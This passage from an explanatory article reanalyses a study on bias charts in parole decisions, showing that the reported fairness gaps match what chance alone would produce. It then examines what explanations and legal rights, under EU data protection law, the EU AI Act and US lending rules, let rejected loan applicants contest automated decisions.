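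The researchers created the recommendations and the charts without a real model. They set the recommendations to be right half of the time for every group, and generated the charts from random numbers, with half showing high bias and half showing low bias. Participants couldn't have used a chart to tell good advice from bad, so if the charts helped, it must have been by making people think harder about fairness.

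Participants were right about 60% of the time in all three conditions. For each participant, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between Black and white candidates and between men and women, ignoring its direction so that opposite biases wouldn't cancel out. The average gap between races fell from 26.6 points to 16.7 and then 11.1, and the gap between sexes fell from 24.5 to 17.2 and then 11.0. Both changes were statistically significant.

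But the conditions also differed in the number of decisions, and a gap calculated this way shrinks as decisions accumulate, even if nobody is biased. Suppose a participant has a 60% chance of being right about any candidate, whatever their race. In the first condition, this person judges four Black and four white candidates. The chance of being right about k of the n candidates in one group is

P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ

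With n = 4, the chances of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 right are 2.6%, 15.4%, 34.6%, 34.6% and 13.0%. Combining these chances for the two groups gives the chance of each possible gap:

| Gap in accuracy | 0 points | 25 points | 50 points | 75 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28.0% | 44.2% | 21.3% | 5.8% | 0.7% |

The average gap is about 27 points for a person with no bias. The next table shows the same calculation for the other two conditions.

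| Condition | Decisions per group | Average gap from chance alone | Reported gap, race | Reported gap, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.7 | 26.6 | 24.5 |
| With recommendation | 8 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| With recommendation and chart | 16 | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.0 |

Every reported gap is at or below the level expected by chance. That level may be slightly lower than the table shows, because half of the candidates in each group reoffended. Someone who usually grants parole will reliably be right about one half and wrong about the other, so luck has less effect on their accuracy. A strong racial bias should have produced gaps larger than chance, so the accuracy figures give no clear sign that participants were biased to begin with or that the charts made them fairer.

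The gaps between races in how often participants denied parole follow the same pattern, at 27.1, 18.8 and 14.4 percentage points. If participants denied parole 40% of the time, chance would again produce gaps of 26.7, 19.2 and 13.7 points.

Before the experiment, Daish and colleagues ran a simulation with synthetic data, and they report that the extra variability from the unequal numbers of decisions was not significant. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. With 48 participants, the expected fall of 13 points between the first and third conditions is more than three times its standard error of about 3.5 points, so it would usually be significant in an ordinary test. They may have tested something else in the simulation, such as average accuracy, which does not change with the number of decisions.

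The share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45% to 53% and then 63%, but these figures also need checking. Half of the candidates reoffended, so random denials would be correct about half the time, and 45% doesn't fit with an overall accuracy of 60%. The 45% could arise if the calculation gave a score of zero to people who denied nobody parole, which is more likely with 8 decisions than with 32.

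The researchers could settle the main question with their existing data. They could draw eight decisions at random from each participant in the second and third conditions, one for each combination of sex, race and reoffending, and compare those with the eight decisions people made alone. If the gaps still fell, the charts or the recommendations would be part of the reason.

Participants rated the system's usability at 75.8 out of 100 when they worked alone, 72.8 with recommendations and 65.2 with charts, though the last condition may also have felt harder because it was the longest. They correctly identified how much bias a chart showed 65% of the time, and whom the bias was against 60% of the time.

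### What people need to contest a decision

Loan officers and judges can compare many cases, but an affected person usually knows only their own. The people Binns and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations they could act on. One said the statistic that 1.5% of women had had their accounts frozen gave "no information you can do anything with". Another approved of a loan refusal because the explanation included how much more income the applicant would have needed.

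That reaction is a problem for anyone treated unfairly. If the applicant with 56 points learns that one more year in the job would be enough to get a loan, the refusal may seem fair, and the applicant may never ask about the postcode.

To contest the refusal, the applicant needs different information:

- **The recorded facts.** If the lender has the wrong number of years or the wrong postcode, the applicant can correct it without arguing about fairness.
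- **Every input that changed the result**, including those the applicant can't alter. Here the letter should say that the postcode took off ten points, and that the applicant would otherwise have scored 66 and got the loan.
- **The reason for using that input**, with evidence. The lender would have to show that people in flagged areas repay less often than others with the same time in the job, and in this example they don't.
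- **A way to object**, with the name of someone who can change the decision, a deadline, and an outside body to approach if that fails.

Fahimi and colleagues warn that explanations help only if organisations provide them and recipients have the resources to use them.

### Legal rights to an explanation

EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means for credit scoring in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, but sending her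 a complex formula would not. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. It would help the lender's applicant, but the ruling doesn't clearly require a lender to vary the input the applicant most wants varied, so the applicant should ask about the postcode specifically.

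The EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. Unlike the data protection rules, which concern decisions based solely on automated processing, it also applies when a loan officer makes the final decision based on the system's output.

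The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. The article on explanations was not postponed, but it covers only systems that those rules classify as high-risk, so rejected applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, examined the Act using the example of a hospital system that helps staff decide which patients can leave intensive care. They point out that most of the Act's duties fall on providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. The Act includes little about what staff who work with a system need, or what they should tell the people affected. A lender could therefore keep good documentation and still give its loan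 officers nothing useful to tell an applicant.

American law requires lenders to notify applicants of a refusal, generally within 30 days of a completed application, and to give the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. These must be the reasons the lender actually used. The official guidance suggests that more than four are unlikely to help, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a lender could give "length of employment" as a reason without saying how many years would have been enough.

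If the lender ranked its reasons by interventional SHAP values, the applicant with 56 points would see postcode listed first, because it contributes more than years in the job. For the two people in group B with three years in the job, each input contributes −6, so the lender could list either one first. For the person with two years in the job and a flagged postcode, years in the job would be listed first.

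None of these explanations would reveal the difference between the two groups, because each describes the decision about one person. If campaigners collected letters from all seven rejected applicants and knew which group each belonged to, they could work out that three people were refused because of their postcode and that all three were in group B. They still couldn't calculate the approval gap, because the 13 people who got loans would have no refusal letters to share.

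Finding the gap between groups requires a record of every decision and of each person's group. American mortgage lenders have to report applicants' race and sex with the outcome, but for most other consumer loans the law generally forbids lenders to ask. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias and to keep technical documentation. The authorities can inspect this documentation, but applicants have no general right to see it.
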